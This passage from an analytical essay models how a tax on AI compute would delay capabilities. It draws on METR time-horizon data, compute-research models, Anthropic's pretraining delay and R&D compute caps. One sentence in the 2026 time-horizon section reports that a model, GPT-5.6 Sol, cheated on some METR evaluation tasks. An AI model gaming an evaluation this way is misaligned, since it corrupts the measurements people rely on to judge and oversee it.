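Now suppose instead that better methods come from experiments, and that A is proportional to E^θ, where E is the compute used for experiments. For A to triple when E grows fivefold, θ must be ln(3) ÷ ln(5), or 0.68. The tax halves E as well as C, so A eventually falls to 62 percent of what it would have been, and effective compute to 31 percent. The delay is

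delay = (1 + θ) × ln(2) ÷ [(1 + θ) × ln(5)] = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months

The factor (1 + θ) cancels, so capabilities are delayed by exactly as long as the training runs. About 3.1 months of the delay come from the smaller run and 2.1 months from the weaker methods.

Having less compute also slows a developer's discovery of better methods, but this adds to the capability delay gradually, because the developer keeps the methods it already has. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the compute spent on experiments, and discoveries get harder as methods improve, the capability delay is 3.1 months when compute is first halved, 4.6 months a year later and 5.0 months after two years.

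The choice between these two assumptions matters much more if budgets stop growing.

| Growth in compute | Delay of the run | Capability delay if algorithms ignore compute | Capability delay if experiments drive algorithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| Hardware improvements only | 20.9 months | 5.6 months | 20.9 months |

The tax delays capabilities by no longer than it delays the run, provided that it cuts experiments by no more than it cuts the run and doesn't slow the later growth of compute. On the fivefold path, a developer's compute returns to its pre-tax level 5.2 months after the tax halves it. By then the developer's methods have improved, so it can't be more than 5.2 months behind, however research works.

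A developer that protects its largest run by cutting experiments can exceed that limit. If it kept the run at full size and halved its experiments, the run would be on time, but its capabilities would eventually be about two months late.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

Whitfill and colleagues apply the assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

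The model has two equations. The first relates the time horizon, Y, to effective compute through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes research:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as methods improve. When E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ ÷ β times E's, so λ ÷ β plays the same role as θ above.

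From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a constant rate. Both can be true in this model only if F is a power law, which makes growth in the logarithm of the time horizon proportional to growth in the logarithm of compute. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon.

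The second equation leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, partly to simplify the mathematics. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster without more chips. As a check, they add human labour, using an estimate that it accounts for two thirds of the research input at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

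With the same numbers, a tax that doubles the cost of compute eventually delays capabilities by 4.5 months if compute grows fivefold a year, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold and the tax doesn't affect hiring. Even with labour as the larger input, the delay is closer to 5.2 months than to 3.1, because the tax still reduces the compute for both the training run and the experiments.

The paper tests whether F is a power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. If F is a power law, each family should form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and every line should have the same slope. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. That rose to 95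 percent after a correction for models that had an inefficient balance of data and parameters.

This evidence is supportive but limited. It covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. Llama was tested on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally tests models. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models, which may mean extra compute brings diminishing returns.

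The slope implies that ten times as much training compute, with the same methods, gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. It also implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, a doubling in cost would delay capabilities by 3.7 months at the low end of that range and 1.6 months at the high end.

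### Slower growth and a one-off tax

In their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assume that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

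These delays are far longer than any in the table above because the effect of slower growth accumulates. Harder tasks come later, so more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. AI systems reach 50 percent reliability two years late on week-long tasks and four years late on month-long tasks. If extra compute does bring diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rises to seven years.

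A one-off tax lowers the level of compute but not its growth rate. In the same model, halving compute shortens the time horizon by a fixed proportion, and growth makes up the loss in 5.2 months if compute grows fivefold a year. Week-long and month-long tasks would both arrive about five months late. The shift from 2029 to 2033 is therefore not an estimate of a chip tax's effect.

A tax that rises every year is closer to what Whitfill and colleagues studied. If it rises fast enough to cancel out hardware improvements, the compute a buyer can get on a fixed budget grows 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. The time horizon grows about 25 percent more slowly, and a milestone that was four years away arrives about 16 months late. By then the tax rate would be more than 700 percent.

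### Time horizons measured in 2026

The forecast's dates already look too late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the frontier time horizon to about 6.5 hours by late June 2026. At that point METR reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

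METR considers none of the three figures robust. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. But even the 11-hour figure implies that time horizons have doubled about every four and a half months since GPT-5. If that pace continued, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon, or about 167 working hours, around the end of 2027. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks, but progress would now have to slow very sharply for a one-month horizon to arrive as late as 2033.

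Other measurements also show faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 revision, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses much of developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

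Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law from the constant growth rates of the time horizon and compute, but the time horizon's growth has since accelerated. The model could still be right about compute if reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, or if developers' research compute also grew faster. But faster progress from any source that doesn't depend on compute shortens the delay from a tax, because developers make up the lost progress sooner.

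### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do a growing share of the research, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. To examine the effect on progress, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies'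 models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Training compute is only part of the compute used for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that increase, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. His calculation uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

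software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a tax halved R&D compute and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 73 percent of its former pace. If AI systems did all the research labour, the tax could reduce that labour too, because those systems run on chips. Halving both would slow progress to 50 percent of its former pace. Replacing people with AI therefore makes research more dependent on compute, which strengthens the case for the assumption behind Whitfill and colleagues' second equation.

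AI-led research could also weaken the assumption if AI systems learn much more from each experiment than human researchers do. In the extreme case, algorithms would improve fast enough to double the growth rate of effective compute, and the tax wouldn't slow that improvement at all. A doubling in cost would then delay capabilities by about 1.5 months instead of 3.1. The upper limit would stay at 5.2 months because it doesn't depend on who does the research. AI-led research makes the delay more uncertain, mostly by lowering the bottom of the range.

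The bottom of that range may be too low. felipecalerof notes that many methods work only at large scale, and that training a model to reason would have achieved little with one as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. A developer that can't afford large experiments may not discover such methods, however clever its researchers are.

Timing could matter more than any of these parameters. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On that timeline, a tax introduced next year would hardly matter, because developers have already installed or ordered many of the chips they would use. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) expects AI to improve more slowly at judgments that are hard to check, such as whether an experiment measures anything useful. In his model,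 that assumption delays AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, which would give a tax more time to work.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A delayed run can have almost no effect on capabilities if everything else continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

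The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because a company can lose its lead over six weeks without much change in when the technology arrives.

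The delay is short because Anthropic postponed one run but didn't stop its research. It can use the waiting chips for other work and apply whatever its researchers discover in the meantime to the postponed run. Its competitors carry on as before. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow it down more than the postponed run does.

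A chip tax would raise the cost of both experiments and training runs for every developer. On the fivefold path, a 20 percent rise in the cost of compute would delay training runs by six weeks for a buyer with a fixed budget, the same as Anthropic's postponement. Capabilities would then arrive three and a half to six weeks late, which is about ten or more times the delay in Lifland's estimate.

The group's estimates for other policies also depend on how much research each policy affects. Amodei has committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*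 (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Cutting research compute directly has a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company uses 64 percent before the cap. According to ronbodkin, compute grows about 2.8-fold a year in the AI Futures Project's model, so growth would take about 17 months to make up for a cut that deep. A one-year delay is therefore plausible, but it requires cutting research compute by more than three quarters. A tax that doubled the cost of compute would cut a fixed-budget buyer's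 research compute by half.

A cap on R&D compute also works sooner than a chip tax. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) counts the immediate slowdown as a cap's main advantage over waiting periods. A chip tax reduces research compute only as developers buy fewer new chips, so most of its effect would take a year or more to appear.

### Progress after a restriction ends

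Some of the time gained by slowing AI can be lost when the restriction ends. In felipecalerof's example, a government bans training runs above a certain capability for six months. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much stronger models than before. He calls this accumulated potential an overhang. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the ban, until they have recovered much of the delayed progress.

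A permanent tax builds up less of an overhang, the gap between the models developers train and those they could have trained without the restriction, than a ban does. Under a tax, developers keep training the largest models they can afford, and the gap stays the same. For a fixed-budget buyer under a 100 percent tax, it is a factor of two. Under a ban that capped runs at today's size, it would be a factor of 5 after one year and 125 after three. A larger gap makes a restriction harder to enforce because developers gain more by breaking it.

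Catch-up becomes a problem if a government repeals the tax. Suppose this happens three years into the earlier example, in which the tax halves purchases and the world's stock of computing power would otherwise triple every year. If purchases immediately return to their untaxed level, most of the delay disappears within a year.

| Time since repeal | Stock if there had been no tax | Actual stock | Delay |
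|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27 | 14 | 7 months |
| One year | 81 | 68 | 2 months |
| Two years | 243 | 230 | under 3 weeks |

In the first year after repeal, the stock grows almost fivefold instead of threefold. Actual growth would probably be slower, because chip makers would have built fewer factories under the tax. With supply short, their margins would rise before deliveries did. Developers that expected repeal might also postpone purchases until the tax ended, which would deepen the cut before repeal and strengthen the rebound afterward.

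felipecalerof also argues that a tax becomes a weaker brake over time, because companies become willing to pay more for compute. This is true if the aim is to keep runs below a fixed size. It isn't true of the delay, since the growth rate of compute without the tax already includes rising budgets.

A more serious problem with a one-off tax is the timing of the delay. felipecalerof wants a slowdown to lengthen what he calls the critical window, the period when AI is advanced enough for safety work to be most useful but not yet very dangerous. Once a one-off tax has had its full effect, it delays the start and end of that window by the same five months, so the window stays the same length. To lengthen it, a government would have to introduce the tax, or keep raising it, during the window.

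A permanent tax could also slow how fast chips improve. felipecalerof suggests that a restriction lasting several years would do this by reducing demand, since manufacturers learn from production and benefit from scale. If hardware improved by 40 percent a year instead of 49 percent, a fixed-budget buyer on the fivefold path would fall about six more weeks behind over three years. He is uncertain whether a tax would slow improvement while chips are scarce, because demand may still exceed what factories can supply.
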